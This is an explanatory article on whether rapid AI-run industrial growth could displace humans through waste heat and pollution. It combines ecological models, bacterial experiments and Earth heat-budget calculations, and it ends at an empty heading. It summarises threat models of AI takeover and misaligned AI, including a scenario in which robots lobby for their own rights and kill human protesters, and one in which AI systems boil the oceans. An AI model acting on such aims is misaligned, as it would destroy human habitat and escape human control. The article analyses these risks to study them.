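# Waste heat and habitat degradation from rapid AI-driven industrial expansion

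## What is the claim that AI-driven industry could displace people by its side effects?

One population can displace another by taking the food, water or ground it needs, or by changing its surroundings until it cannot live there. Writers on the risks of advanced artificial intelligence have often described the first, in which AI systems use up the land, the sunlight or even the atoms that people depend on. Some have also described the second, in which AI-run factories, power stations and data centres multiply so quickly that their pollution and waste heat (the heat that energy ends up as after use) make Earth unfit for people. This would happen while there was still enough of everything that people and machines both need. Nobody would have to intend it, much as a town's sewage can kill the fish downstream without anyone meaning it to.

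### Taking and spoiling

Ecologists use the term *exploitation competition* when one organism harms another by using up a resource that both need. Macmillan's textbook chapter *Competition can occur through exploitation or direct interference* uses desert rodents and ants that eat the same seeds as its standard example. They can harm each other without ever meeting, because each seed that one eats leaves fewer for the other.

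*Interference competition* is direct harm to a rival, for instance by attacking or poisoning it, whether or not any resource is scarce. In the deserts of New Mexico, long-legged ants plug the nests of red harvester ants with stones and soil early in the morning. The harvester ants spend several hours digging themselves out while their rivals forage almost alone. Black walnut trees harm their rivals chemically. Their leaves, bark, roots and husks contain juglone, a compound that blocks certain enzymes in other plants, and few species grow underneath.

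A power station that warms a river until the trout die does not quite fit either term, because it does not eat what trout eat and gains nothing from their absence. Under strict usage, this is not competition. In *The Meanings of Competition*, Birch (1957) identified four ways biologists used the word and recommended keeping only the narrowest, in which animals either use a common resource that is in short supply or harm one another while seeking it. A better term for what happens to the trout is *habitat degradation*, a change in physical or chemical conditions that makes a place less fit for a species, whether or not anyone intends it. Habitat degradation can overlap with interference (the walnut's poison sits in the soil, so the tree degrades the ground as well as harming its neighbours), but the power station is clearly a case of habitat degradation and not interference.

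One act can be both consumption and degradation. When loggers clear a forest, they consume the old trunks that woodpeckers nest in. They also degrade the habitat of salamanders, which don't need the timber but live in the leaf litter. Without the canopy, the sun dries out the litter and the salamanders die.

The right remedy depends on how the displacement happens. In the logged forests of central Pennsylvania, a fern that once made up less than 3 percent of the undergrowth now dominates it in more than a third of the woods, and few young trees come up through it. Foresters long assumed that the ferns were shading out the young trees. Royo and Carson tested this in an experiment published in 2008, which Macmillan recounts. They fenced rodents out of some small plots but not others, and removed the ferns from some plots of each kind. Inside the fences, few beech seeds disappeared and few sugar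 maple seedlings died, with or without ferns. Outside the fences, losses were heavy under the ferns, which had been sheltering the mice and voles that ate the seeds and seedlings. But ferns held back red maple even inside the fences, which suggested that the two were competing for resources. A fence therefore protects beech but does little for red maple. Similarly, guaranteeing people a share of the world's farmland would not protect them from lethal heat, and a cap on heat would not feed people who had lost their fields.

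### The argument

Set out in steps, the claim about AI is this:

1. Industry run by AI systems could grow very large, to many times the size of today's whole economy.
2. As it grew, its side effects would pass what people can tolerate before the inputs that people and industry share ran out.
3. Those directing the growth, whether people or AI systems, would not restrain it in time.
4. Therefore people would lose much or all of Earth as a place to live, without anyone having aimed at that.

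The first premise rests on the idea of an *industrial explosion*, meaning accelerating growth of physical industry once AI-run factories and robots can build more of themselves. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, gave an early, blunt version of this idea, which Stairs quotes from Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers* (2021). Sutskever thought it fairly likely that data centres and power stations would before long cover the entire surface of the Earth, because the first thing anyone would ask a data centre full of very capable AIs is "Can you please go and build another one?" Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* estimates that solar power on Earth could increase the economy's energy capture about 3,000 times. This estimate is an upper limit and doesn't address whether anyone would build that much, or how fast.

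The second premise distinguishes this claim from the older explanation based on shortage. It holds that industry's side effects would become deadly before resources ran out or industry took what people need to live. If copper or fuel ran out early, growth would stall before the side effects became deadly. If industry took the farmland first, people would starve in a cool and fairly clean world, and the older explanation would be correct. *Land conversion*, the turning of farmland or wild land over to industrial use, fits partly under both explanations because it takes an input that people need and also alters the surrounding climate and water.

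The third premise usually involves *misaligned AI*, meaning an AI system that pursues aims its developers and users did not intend. *The Problem*, a statement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, explains why its researchers expect such systems. Developers train a modern AI system by rewarding certain behaviour rather than writing its goals directly, so the system may end up pursuing something that merely went along with the reward during training. MIRI compares this to human appetite. Natural selection favoured people who ate well, and it left them with a taste for sugar and fat that served its purpose until there was junk food. An AI system that acquired its goals this way might have no reason to preserve a breathable, temperate Earth.

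MIRI's researchers put the chance of human extinction above 90 percent if governments do not act soon. Many people who share their general worry think that estimate is far too high. The third premise does not depend on it, because rival companies or governments, each afraid of falling behind, could also fail to restrain growth even if their AI systems did exactly as asked.

The conclusion is weaker than "everyone dies", because people could lose their habitat and still survive. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, by Ryan Greenblatt, raises the possibility that AI systems with a slight concern for people might boil the oceans and destroy the biosphere while keeping humans alive in a shelter.

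### The units

Most of the quantities in the argument are rates of energy use. A watt (W) is one joule of energy per second. A gigawatt (GW) is a billion watts, a terawatt (TW) a trillion, and a petawatt (PW) a thousand trillion. People now use about 20 TW of *primary energy*, which is the energy in fuel or another source before conversion losses.

The effect of waste heat on climate depends less on the total than on the amount per unit of area, so scientists measure it in watts per square metre (W/m²). Earth's surface, including land and sea, is about 510 trillion square metres. For a present-day comparison, Nolan (2025) reports in *AI Is Going to Kill Everyone You Love. The Surprise Is How* that the data centre Meta is building in Richland Parish, Louisiana, will draw 2.3 GW, twice what New Orleans uses on its hottest days.

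| Quantity | Power | Spread over Earth's whole surface |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's Louisiana data centre | 2.3 GW | 0.0000045 W/m² |
| World primary energy use today | about 20 TW | 0.04 W/m² |
| Fifty times today's use | 1 PW | 2 W/m² |
| Forethought's ceiling for solar power on Earth (3,000 times today's use) | about 60 PW | about 120 W/m² |

World energy use today equals the draw of nearly nine thousand such data centres, but averages only 0.04 W/m² over the planet's surface. The 120 W/m² in the bottom row is the energy that solar panels would capture. Much of that sunlight would have warmed the ground anyway, so not all of it is added heat, whereas all energy from fusion, fission or fossil fuel is new to the surface.

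### Versions of the story

The most detailed account of people being displaced without anyone intending it is *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, by a mathematician and an AI safety researcher (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025). The paper sorts the ways AI could cause the death of all or almost all humans by who, if anyone, intended to kill: states, other institutions, individuals, AI systems themselves, or nobody. It gives a story for each category. The story for "nobody", which the paper calls unintentional omnicide, goes as follows.

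By 2026 language models handle business correspondence in many sectors, and customers who reach a human ask for a machine instead. Humanoid robots become common as assistants from 2027, and eventually make up perhaps 2 percent of the human-shaped figures in a big city. They listen patiently and keep secrets, and many people come to regard them as friends. By 2028 or 2029 people widely debate whether the robots are sentient. The robots join the debate, since many have owners or makers who trained or asked them to argue their own case. More and more jurisdictions grant certain robots legal rights comparable to those of humans. AI systems also enter politics, first as advisers to human politicians who all but promise to approve whatever they recommend, and later, in some countries, as elected officials. Measurable parts of the economy improve.

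In 2030 fleets of unionised robots join the workforce as legal persons. They pledge their earnings to charity and pay small dividends to the people who created and backed them. Soon they are the main producers and consumers of goods and services, and humans become a minority of customers and then of voters. Industries in which robots serve robots push stock indices up. In one region after another, farming becomes less profitable than covering the fields with solar panels and other infrastructure for machines, and food supplies dwindle. In some regions pollution that is toxic to humans increases, and no one with economic power objects because it doesn't harm machines. People protest without effect. Some turn to violence, and the machines kill them "as pests". Within a few years of the world abandoning agriculture, most of the remaining humans have died of starvation or other side effects of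 the machine economy.

Very little in this scenario requires AI to be misaligned in the dramatic sense. The robots make pledges to charity and win elections. People are displaced because they can no longer outbid anyone for land and have lost their political majority.

The story mixes the two mechanisms. Most of the deaths come from the loss of food. Solar panels and wheat need the same land and sunlight, so the loss of the fields is a clear case of exploitation competition. The toxins are habitat degradation, but they appear in only one sentence and affect only some regions. Heat isn't mentioned. The killing of violent protesters is a direct attack, which fits neither mechanism. Critch and Tsimerman offer the story as a possibility to be avoided and attach no probabilities or quantities to it, so it doesn't help settle the question of order in the second premise. It does make the third premise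 easier to picture, because each step is profitable or popular when it happens, and by the time the harm is obvious the people who suffer it can no longer stop it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI discuss heat in the ninth chapter of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). The chapter's speculative technologies, which they list in *Why did you write the ending in the way that you did?*, a page of the book's online supplement, include boiling the oceans as coolant. This example combines shortage with side effects, because the machines use up the water, and the heat and steam would make the planet uninhabitable. Yudkowsky and Soares put more emphasis on shortage. In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, another page of the supplement, they say the likeliest outcome is that AI "consumes the Earth for resources". Yudkowsky's essay *The Sun is big, but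 superintelligences will not spare Earth* gives a purer example of shortage, in which AI systems take all the sunlight and people go without.

Paul Christiano, another AI alignment researcher, made the side-effect claim on its own most clearly, in a comment on Soares's post *But why would the AI kill us?*. Soares had argued that an indifferent AI would burn the biosphere for energy, or would enclose the Sun and leave Earth to freeze. Christiano replied that the energy in the biosphere was negligible. He thought that developing as fast as possible would "wreck the human habitat and incidentally kill a lot of people", and that damage to Earth's climate from the byproducts of rapid industrialisation was much more important than the enclosed Sun and easier to believe. He gave no figures for the heat or the pollution.

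## Can a population be driven out while its resources are still plentiful?

Christiano's claim assumes that a population can lose its habitat while its resources are still plentiful. Ecologists have observed this in laboratory cultures, on the sea floor and in deserts. It requires one population that changes its surroundings faster than they recover, and a neighbouring population that tolerates the change less well.

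When species compete only for a resource, the one that can survive on the lowest level of that resource wins, because it keeps growing after its rivals have begun to starve. This rule assumes that nothing else in the environment changes. If a competitor also warms or poisons the environment, the species that needs the least may die out while the resource is still plentiful.

### A model with numbers

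Suppose two populations, H and N, live on the same resource R, and N also raises some condition E, such as the temperature or the concentration of a toxin. Two equations describe a year:

growth rate of H = g × R/(R + K) − (m + cE)

change in E = aN − bE

g is H's growth rate when it has all the food it can use, and K is the amount of R at which H grows half that fast. H's ordinary death rate is m, and each unit of E adds c to it. Each year, every member of N adds a units of E, and a fraction b of the existing E drains away, cools or breaks down.

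E stops changing when aN equals bE, so it settles at aN/b. If each member of N adds 0.1 unit a year and 5 percent of E decays each year, E settles at 2N.

Now suppose H grows 5 percent a year when fully fed, loses 1 percent a year to ordinary deaths, and loses another 0.1 percent a year for each unit of E. With unlimited food, its net growth falls to zero when E reaches 40, which is H's tolerance. Twenty members of N are enough to raise E to that level. With 30 members, E settles at 60 and H shrinks by at least 2 percent a year, so it halves at least every 35 years.

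Extra food barely raises the E that H can survive. If R is nine times K, H can survive an E of up to 35. Increasing R to ninety-nine times K raises that limit only to 39.5, and no amount of food raises it to 40. This result depends on H's growth levelling off as R increases, as it does in all real organisms. If growth rose in proportion to R without limit, enough food could make up for any amount of poison.

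If H's tolerance is T, H begins to die out when N exceeds bT/a. Side effects therefore harm H before R runs short if bT/a is smaller than the number of N at which R runs short. If R could support 200 members of N, H would be in decline when there were 20.

N also has a tolerance. If N stops growing when E reaches 30, it levels off at 15 members, E stays at 30, and H keeps growing slowly. N can therefore drive H out for good only if N tolerates a higher E than H does.

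That protection weakens when damage lags behind growth. E takes years to build up towards aN/b, and while N grows at a steady rate r, E reaches only aN/(r + b). The table shows what happens if E does no harm to N, and N stops growing on the day E reaches 40.

| N doubles every | Size of N when E reaches 40 | Years since N passed 20 | Where E ends up if N then stays level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 years | 26 | 18 | 51 |
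| 10 years | 48 | 13 | 95 |
| 2 years | 160 | 6 | 320 |

E is a fair guide to future harm when growth is slow. But with a two-year doubling time, E is only 5 when N passes the safe limit of 20, and stopping growth at the first sign of harm is far too late. Holding E at 40 would require removing seven-eighths of N at once.

A delay can also remove the protection H gets from N being the more delicate population. If N grows at up to 35 percent a year, slowing steadily to zero as E approaches 30, it still overshoots to about 60 members, four times the number it can sustain. E peaks near 47 and stays above H's limit for roughly a dozen years. With the gentle death rates used here, H loses less than 1 percent a year and recovers. If deaths rose steeply beyond the limit, as they do for bacteria in acid, H could die out before N fell back.

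### Bacteria that spoil their own medium

Bacteria allow a direct test because they multiply quickly and an experimenter can supply as much food as needed. Ratzke, Denk and Gore (2018), in *Ecological suicide in microbes*, grew a soil bacterium of the genus *Paenibacillus* in a liquid containing 1 percent glucose, starting at a neutral pH of 7. As the bacteria fed on the sugar, they secreted organic acids that lowered the pH to about 4, which is too acidic for them to survive. Their numbers climbed and then collapsed, and after 24 hours the researchers found no living cells.

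To check that acid was killing the bacteria, the researchers added phosphate buffer, which resists changes in acidity. At 10 millimolar the bacteria died out, at 14 they died more slowly, and at 100 they survived. Cultures with little glucose lived, while those with more grew denser, acidified the liquid and died, the reverse of food's usual effect. Moderate doses of an antibiotic, alcohol or salt saved the population by limiting its growth.

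With an intermediate amount of buffer, dense cultures died within a day while sparse ones grew. When the researchers moved a hundredth of each culture into fresh liquid every day, these populations swung up and down, because a culture that became crowded left few survivors for the next day and a sparse one left many. Ratzke and colleagues distinguish these die-offs from ordinary overshoot, in which a population outgrows its food, falls and recovers at a lower level. The unbuffered cultures could not recover, because the liquid no longer supported any bacteria of that kind.

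They also tested how common such self-destruction is. From 119 soil strains, they picked those that changed acidity most strongly and obtained results for 21. Five died out in weak buffer but survived in strong buffer. Four more grew better in strong buffer, eleven showed little difference, and one grew better in weak buffer. About a quarter of these 21 strains therefore destroyed themselves, but this share can't be generalized to all soil bacteria because the strains were selected for changing acidity strongly.

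In *Modifying and reacting to the environmental pH can drive bacterial interactions*, Ratzke and Gore (2018) grew *Pseudomonas veronii*, which makes its surroundings alkaline although it grows best in mild acid, together with *Lactobacillus plantarum*, which dies in alkaline conditions. Every day they moved a tenth of the culture into fresh medium with new sugar. Both species died, an outcome the researchers call "extended suicide". Because *Lactobacillus* received new food each day, starvation cannot explain its death. With more buffer, *Pseudomonas* survived and still displaced *Lactobacillus*, though ordinary competition for food may have contributed here.

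Another pair of bacteria shows even more clearly that abundant resources can themselves cause a population's extinction. *Lactobacillus* makes its medium acidic and thrives in acid, while *Corynebacterium ammoniagenes* makes its medium alkaline and thrives in those conditions. Ratzke and Gore mixed the two in proportions from 1 to 99 percent, and the species that was initially more abundant drove the other extinct. When they left out the glucose and urea that the bacteria turn into acid and alkali, the acidity did not change and both species survived.

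Ratzke and Gore had predicted these results with a model much like the one above. In their model, each species grows fastest at a preferred acidity and dies when conditions move too far from it, and each raises or lowers the acidity in proportion to its numbers. Food only limits how many bacteria the medium can hold. The model was right about which outcomes to look for, but not in every detail. It predicted that *Serratia marcescens*, which acidifies its medium, would destroy itself when grown alone from a very alkaline start, but it survived in the experiment. The model also allowed for two species that would each die alone but survive together by cancelling each other's effects. The researchers could not produce such a pair, although they did find *Serratia* keeping *Pseudomonas* alive.

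The effect is weaker but still substantial outside these chosen pairs. *Systematic profiling of growth interactions in human gut microbiome species* tested how gut bacteria grew in liquid that other strains had already used. Across more than 1,200 combinations, the liquid's acidity alone predicted growth with a correlation of 0.54, which accounts for a little under a third of the variation. The rest must come from other things, including food the earlier strain had eaten.

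### When poisoning a neighbour pays

Acid is a by-product of feeding, so bacteria release it whether or not they benefit from its effects. Making a poison specifically to harm competitors takes extra resources. In 1981, Chao and Levin studied strains of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* that make colicin, a toxin that kills related strains. This is interference competition, and making the toxin causes the producers to grow more slowly than the strains they kill.

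In well-mixed liquid, the toxin producers increased their share of the population only when they already made up more than about 2% of the bacteria. In soft agar, a jelly that holds each colony in place, their share grew even when they started at one in a million. Killing a rival frees food in both settings. In the liquid, the surviving rivals get as much of that food as the producers do, so a rare producer bears the burden of making toxin but shares the benefit. In the jelly, toxin seeps out of a colony and kills the rivals in a ring around it, leaving the food there to the colony.

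Spatial structure can also protect sensitive bacteria. *Droplet printing reveals the importance of micron-scale structure for bacterial ecology* explains that patches of these bacteria may meet the toxin only at their edges, whereas mixing brings every sensitive cell within reach of a producer. Whether distance helps or harms therefore depends on how far the toxin travels and which bacteria take over the cleared ground.

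A toxic spill can drive the population out of a single valley and let the polluter buy the land cheaply. Heat that spreads through the whole atmosphere gives its producer no private advantage, so nobody would choose it as a weapon. It can still accumulate, because it is a by-product of industrial activity that is profitable for other reasons.

### Ecosystem engineers

Larger organisms alter their surroundings too. *Organisms as ecosystem engineers* (Jones, Lawton and Shachak, 1994) introduced the term "ecosystem engineers" for organisms that change the supply of resources to other species by altering the physical state of living or non-living material. Beavers, for example, dam streams with felled trees, and the resulting ponds help water animals but harm the land animals whose ground they cover. Jones and colleagues treat engineering as separate from eating and being eaten, because a beaver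 doesn't supply water in the way that prey supplies meat.

The cases Jones and colleagues collected include exclusion without a food shortage. Large animals that feed on sea-floor mud churn it until it is too unstable for creatures that sit on the surface and filter food from the water, and the filter-feeders disappear. The researchers accept this as a kind of competitive exclusion, but point out that the mechanism is plainly different from competition for food.

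They list six factors that determine how much an engineer matters. Three correspond to terms in the model: the effect of each individual (a), the density of the population (N), and how long the changes last after the engineer has gone (the inverse of b). The others are how widely the population is spread, how long it has been there, and how many resources and species its changes touch. A bird's nest scores low on nearly all six, whereas mounds that burrowing rodents build over generations can last for thousands of years.

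Two of their observations bear on the AI argument. They expect the effects of engineers to be lopsided. For example, a beaver dam can ruin a place for land animals, but losing those animals doesn't affect the beaver. The engineer then gets no feedback that would make it stop. They also think that people damage the environment mainly through the unintended consequences of what they build, so intent makes little difference to the result.

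Cheatgrass, a Eurasian grass now found in the western United States, is a real-world example of this process. Shrubs and bunchgrasses in the deserts there grow far apart because water is scarce, and fire once had trouble crossing the bare ground between them. *Refining the cheatgrass–fire cycle in the Great Basin* describes how annual grasses from abroad have filled those gaps, helped by livestock and other disturbance. Cheatgrass dies each year and stays standing as dry fuel, which carries fire from shrub to shrub and so opens more ground for the grass. According to *Taxonomic Description of Stenodiplosis tectori n. sp*, a paper on a midge that attacks cheatgrass seed, land dominated by the grass has burned two to four times as often as native vegetation since 1980, and large parts of the sagebrush country now hold little else. The grass also lives in symbiosis with a local fungus that helps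 its seeds withstand the heat. It therefore both causes more fire and copes with it better, the combination that lets N displace H in the model.

Invading grasses other than cheatgrass also promote fire. Mack and D'Antonio (1998) counted 14 cases in which invading grasses had made fires more frequent or more intense, and in at least two of them the cycle started without earlier disturbance. But it's hard to say how much of the damage in the American West is due to fire. Cheatgrass also competes with native plants for soil moisture, as *Modeling cheatgrass distribution, abundance, and response to climate change* notes, and that is ordinary exploitation competition. Livestock matter too. On ungrazed land, native plants usually come back after a fire and cheatgrass remains scarce, according to *Livestock Use on Public Lands in the Western USA Exacerbates Climate Change*. *Research gaps limit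 understanding of invasion‑fire cycles* (2025), a review, leaves open how large a part the fire cycle plays in plant invasions.

### How people have displaced other species

The largest body of evidence concerns humans' effect on wildlife. According to LEO Network's summary, in 2019 IPBES, the intergovernmental body that assesses the state of nature, ranked changes in land and sea use first among the direct causes of decline, followed by direct exploitation (hunting, fishing and logging), climate change, pollution and invasive species.

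Land and sea use leads the causes of recent biodiversity loss less firmly than a ranked list implies. Jaureguiberry, Titeux and colleagues (2022), in *The direct drivers of recent global anthropogenic biodiversity loss*, screened 45,162 studies gathered for the IPBES assessment and analysed the 163 that compared at least two causes. Land and sea use ranked first and exploitation second, but the gap between them could easily be due to chance, although it was statistically significant on land alone. At sea, exploitation ranked first and climate change second. Pollution ranked third overall, ahead of climate change, and nearly 30 percent of the comparisons between causes went against the general order.

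Complete extinctions show a different pattern. Kristen Saban and John Wiens of the University of Arizona examined 912 species that died out over the past 500 years, as Stolte (2025) reports in *Extinction rates have slowed across many plant and animal groups, study shows*. Most had lived only on islands, where the usual cause was invasive species, such as the rats, pigs and goats that people brought. On continents the main cause was habitat loss, which is also the main threat to species now. Saban and Wiens found no evidence that climate change had increased extinctions over the last 200 years, though Wiens warned against taking that as a guide to the future. *How many species in the United States warrant consideration* identified 2,204 US species that may need legal protection. Habitat destruction threatened 92 percent of them and over-use 7 percent, and many faced several threats at once.

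A widespread threat may not be the one that kills fastest. In *Halting predicted vertebrate declines requires tackling multiple drivers of biodiversity loss*, Capdevila, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) followed 3,129 vertebrate populations and compared those exposed to different threats.

| Threat | Share of populations exposed | Average yearly change when it is the only threat |
|---|---|---|
| Exploitation | 30.6% | −0.9% |
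| Habitat loss | 27.2% | −0.4% |
| Pollution | 7.2% | −1.8% |
| Climate change | 6.1% | −3.1% |
| Invasive species | 5.7% | −6.0% |
| Disease | 3.0% | −4.6% |
| None | 20.0% | +1.7% |

The uncertainty is very large. The range for invasive species alone runs from a loss of 31 percent a year to a gain of 10 percent, and the range in every other row of the table also includes zero. Capdevila and colleagues estimate that removing exploitation would improve the overall trend more than removing any other single threat, because exploitation is so common. Removing habitat loss would help about a fifth as much. In their data, direct killing still matters more than you would expect from the standard ranking.

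These figures support the part of the AI argument that people have pushed out many species without targeting them or needing to eat or fight them. The figures give much less support to the idea that those species still had plenty to live on. Watson (2019) told the US House of Representatives that the main form of "land-use change" was the conversion of native habitat to agriculture. A wheat field takes the ground, water and sunlight that the prairie depended on, so much of the damage attributed to land-use change is loss of shared resources. Pollution and climate change are closer to pure habitat degradation, but they come below land use and exploitation in both rankings.

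Some of these deaths have no single cause. In Hawaii, introduced pigs disturb the forest as they forage, and mosquitoes that carry malaria and pox to birds spread into the disturbed ground. *Global Patterns and Drivers of Avian Extinctions* gives this as an example of invasive species and habitat damage acting together. Dividing the blame by percentages would be arbitrary, because there would be fewer mosquitoes without the pigs, and the birds might have tolerated both the pigs and the mosquitoes if there had been no malaria.

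### Colonial New England

The same difficulty arises when people displace other people. William Cronon's *Changes in the Land* (1983) describes how English farming altered New England in the seventeenth century. Native communities in southern New England grew maize in unfenced fields, moved between seasonal sites, and burned the undergrowth to keep the woods open and good for game. The colonists let their cattle and pigs roam, and the animals ate standing maize. Pigs also dug up the clam banks where people gathered food at low tide. Cattle compacted the soil, ploughs stripped away native plants, and streams in cleared country flooded in spring and dried up in summer.

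Alfred Crosby's *Ecological Imperialism* (1986) describes the plants that travelled with the farmers. European weeds had long lived alongside grazing animals and ploughs, and they spread over the ground that imported livestock had broken up. The livestock fed on many of these weeds, so the plants and animals made the land more suitable for each other and more like the country the settlers had left.

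In 1642 Miantonomi, a Narragansett leader, urged other Native communities to unite against the English. He complained that the colonists' cattle ate the grass and their hogs spoiled the clam banks, and he expected his people to starve. New England at that time is therefore a poor example of people dying amid plenty, because the habitat degradation he described destroyed the food.

Livestock were not the main cause of death either. By Cronon's figures, the Native population of New England fell from more than 70,000 in 1600 to fewer than 12,000 in 1675. A great epidemic struck the coast between 1616 and 1619, before the Plymouth colonists landed and several years before their first cattle arrived, so livestock cannot have caused those deaths. Smallpox followed in 1633. Crosby considered germs the main reason Europeans were able to replace the inhabitants of temperate lands overseas. The colonists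 also killed many people in the Pequot War of 1636–38 and in King Philip's War, which began in 1675, and they took land by purchase, pressure and force.

After the first epidemic, the causes are hard to separate. Disease emptied fields that colonists then claimed as vacant. Roaming livestock made the remaining fields harder to farm, which encouraged people to sell, and quarrels over animals and land helped cause war. Hungry and displaced people were more likely to die in the next outbreak. It is unknown how many would have kept their land if the English had fenced in their pigs but still brought smallpox.

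### Where the comparison with machines breaks down

The colonists and their cattle needed much the same air, water and temperatures as the people they displaced. They could not have pushed any of these far beyond human limits without dying too. Disease, the main cause of death among the displaced, was different because childhood exposure had left many colonists immune to smallpox. Machines would have that kind of advantage over a much wider range of conditions. A robot doesn't need clean air or drinking water. The advantage is less certain with heat, since computers have to stay cool and cooling becomes harder as the surroundings warm.

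The comparison with bacteria is misleading in the opposite direction, because the bacteria lived in a few drops of liquid they could not leave and could not foresee the crash. Ratzke and colleagues suspect that evolution fails to prevent the crash because a cell that feeds quickly does better than a restrained neighbour, even when fast feeding kills them all. Normal strains of several *Burkholderia* species do avoid it, by sensing their own density through chemical signals and switching their metabolism before the medium turns deadly, while mutants without the signals destroy themselves. Engineers can go much further by measuring the damage, forecasting it, and redesigning a factory to do less harm per unit produced, so the value of *a* in the model is partly a choice.

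That choice is wide for toxins, because a plant can capture or avoid many of them. It is much narrower for waste heat, because better design can reduce the heat but not eliminate it, and the planet can lose it only by radiating it to space.

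## At what level of energy use does Earth's heat budget bind?

Earth has to get warmer to radiate more waste heat into space. One degree of warming would take about 30 times today's energy use if the climate amplifies waste heat as it does other kinds of heating, and about 85 times if it doesn't. At roughly 500 to 1,000 times today's use, the atmosphere would be radiating as much heat as it can, and the oceans would begin to evaporate completely.

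### What comes in and what goes out

Earth's *heat budget* is the balance between the energy it takes in and the heat it radiates to space. Sunlight delivers about 1,360 W/m² to a surface directly facing the Sun. Earth's surface has four times the area of the disc of sunlight it intercepts, so the average over the surface is 340 W/m². Clouds, ice and bright ground reflect about 30 percent of this, a fraction called Earth's *albedo*. Earth absorbs the remaining 240 W/m² or so, or about 122 PW over the whole surface. To keep a steady temperature, it must radiate the same amount.

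Earth currently radiates slightly less energy than it absorbs. *Low simulated radiation limit for runaway greenhouse climates* (Goldblatt, Robinson and colleagues, 2013) cites measurements of 239.4 W/m² absorbed and 238.5 W/m² emitted. The difference of 0.9 W/m² warms the planet.

Human energy use, at 0.04 W/m², is much smaller than any of these numbers. In *Waste Heat and Habitability*, Balbi and Lingam (2025) compare it with the *forcing*, or imposed change in the heat budget, from greenhouse gases. That forcing is 2.7 W/m², nearly seventy times as large, so waste heat explains almost none of today's global warming.

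Replacing coal with nuclear fusion would stop the carbon dioxide emissions but not the waste heat. Wind and water power add little net heat because they mostly redirect energy that would have become heat anyway. Solar panels fall in between, since they add heat only where they are darker than the ground they cover.

Balbi and Lingam estimate that at least half of the energy that society converts becomes waste heat during the conversion. Most of the rest becomes heat soon afterwards, for example when a car brakes or a computer finishes a calculation. A more efficient machine does more work for each unit of heat, but an industry that uses 1 PW still releases about 1 PW of heat. Balbi and Lingam therefore treat energy use and waste heat as equal, and the calculations below use the same assumption.

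### From heat to temperature

A warm body radiates heat in proportion to the fourth power of its temperature in kelvins (K), which are the same size as degrees Celsius but start at absolute zero. Earth's surface averages 288 K, or 15 °C, and emits about 390 W/m². Only about 240 W/m², or about 61 percent of that, leaves the planet, because greenhouse gases and clouds absorb much of the surface's radiation and send some of it back down.

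If waste heat adds Q watts per square metre, the balance becomes:

S(1 − A)/4 + Q = τσT⁴

S is the sunlight on a surface facing the Sun (1,360 W/m²), and A is the albedo (0.3). T is the temperature of Earth's surface in kelvins, and τ is the fraction of the surface's radiation that escapes to space (0.61). σ is the Stefan–Boltzmann constant (5.67 × 10⁻⁸ W/m² per K⁴), which relates temperature to the rate of radiation.

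Let T₀ be the surface temperature without waste heat, and ΔT the warming that waste heat causes. Dividing the equation by the same equation with Q set to zero removes τ and σ, and leaves the formula that Balbi and Lingam use:

ΔT/T₀ = (1 + 4Q/((1 − A)S))^(1/4) − 1

An industry that uses 1 PW would warm Earth by 0.59 K. Averaged over Earth's surface, its energy use (Q) is 1.96 W/m², so 4Q is 7.84 W/m². Dividing this by (1 − A)S, which is 952 W/m², gives 0.0082. The fourth root of 1.0082 is 1.00205, and subtracting 1 and multiplying by 288 K gives the warming.

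For modest amounts of heat, warming is nearly proportional to Q, at 0.3 K per W/m². Warming of 1 K therefore takes about 3.3 W/m², or 1.7 PW over Earth's whole surface.

### What the formula omits

The formula treats τ and A as constant, but both fall as Earth warms. Warmer air holds more water vapour, which is a greenhouse gas, and this lowers τ. Snow and ice melt and expose darker ground or water, which lowers A. Each of these is a *climate feedback*, a change caused by warming that then increases or reduces the warming. Balbi and Lingam acknowledge that their formula probably understates the warming because it omits these feedbacks.

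Climate scientists usually express the combined effect of the feedbacks as the warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. *The Runaway Greenhouse* (Goldblatt and Watson, 2012) gives the standard figure of about 3 K, with a likely range of 1.5 to 4.5 K. A doubling adds a forcing of about 3.7 W/m², so the central figure implies 0.8 K of warming for each W/m². Warming of 1 K therefore takes only about 1.25 W/m², or 0.64 PW over Earth's whole surface. It would take 1.3 PW if a doubling caused 1.5 K of warming, and 0.4 PW if it caused 4.5 K.

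This table compares the two assumptions. The column without feedbacks uses the full fourth-power formula, and the one with feedbacks multiplies 0.8 K by the added heat.

| Warming | Heat needed without feedbacks | Multiple of today's use | Heat needed with feedbacks | Multiple of today's use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 K | 3.3 W/m² (1.7 PW) | 85 | 1.25 W/m² (0.64 PW) | 32 |
| 6 K | 20 W/m² (10 PW) | 520 | 7.5 W/m² (3.8 PW) | 190 |
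| 12 K | 42 W/m² (22 PW) | 1,080 | 15 W/m² (7.7 PW) | 380 |

Balbi and Lingam take 6 K of warming as a level at which ecosystems might collapse worldwide, and they cite research in which 12 K makes large parts of Earth too hot for humans to endure. Whatever the right threshold for people is, feedbacks more than halve the energy use needed to reach it.

The table counts only waste heat and measures warming from today's climate. Measured from the pre-industrial climate, the allowance is smaller because existing greenhouse gases already contribute to the warming. With feedbacks, 6 K of warming takes 7.5 W/m² of forcing, and existing greenhouse gases supply 2.7 W/m² of that. The remaining 4.8 W/m² corresponds to 2.4 PW of waste heat. An industrial expansion that burned fossil fuel would shrink the allowance further.

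These are also the temperatures at which Earth would eventually settle, but the oceans delay the warming because they absorb so much heat. The delay is about seven years at the standard sensitivity for the top 100 metres of water alone, and the deep ocean takes centuries. If industry doubled every year or two, the temperature rise would therefore lag well behind the heat already being released, as the damage did in the fast-growth case of the two-population model.

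The figures with feedbacks become unreliable towards the bottom of the table because they are based on the assumption that each extra watt warms the planet as much as the one before. That assumption holds reasonably well for small changes, but it can fail badly as Earth approaches the most heat that a humid atmosphere can radiate to space.

### Earlier estimates

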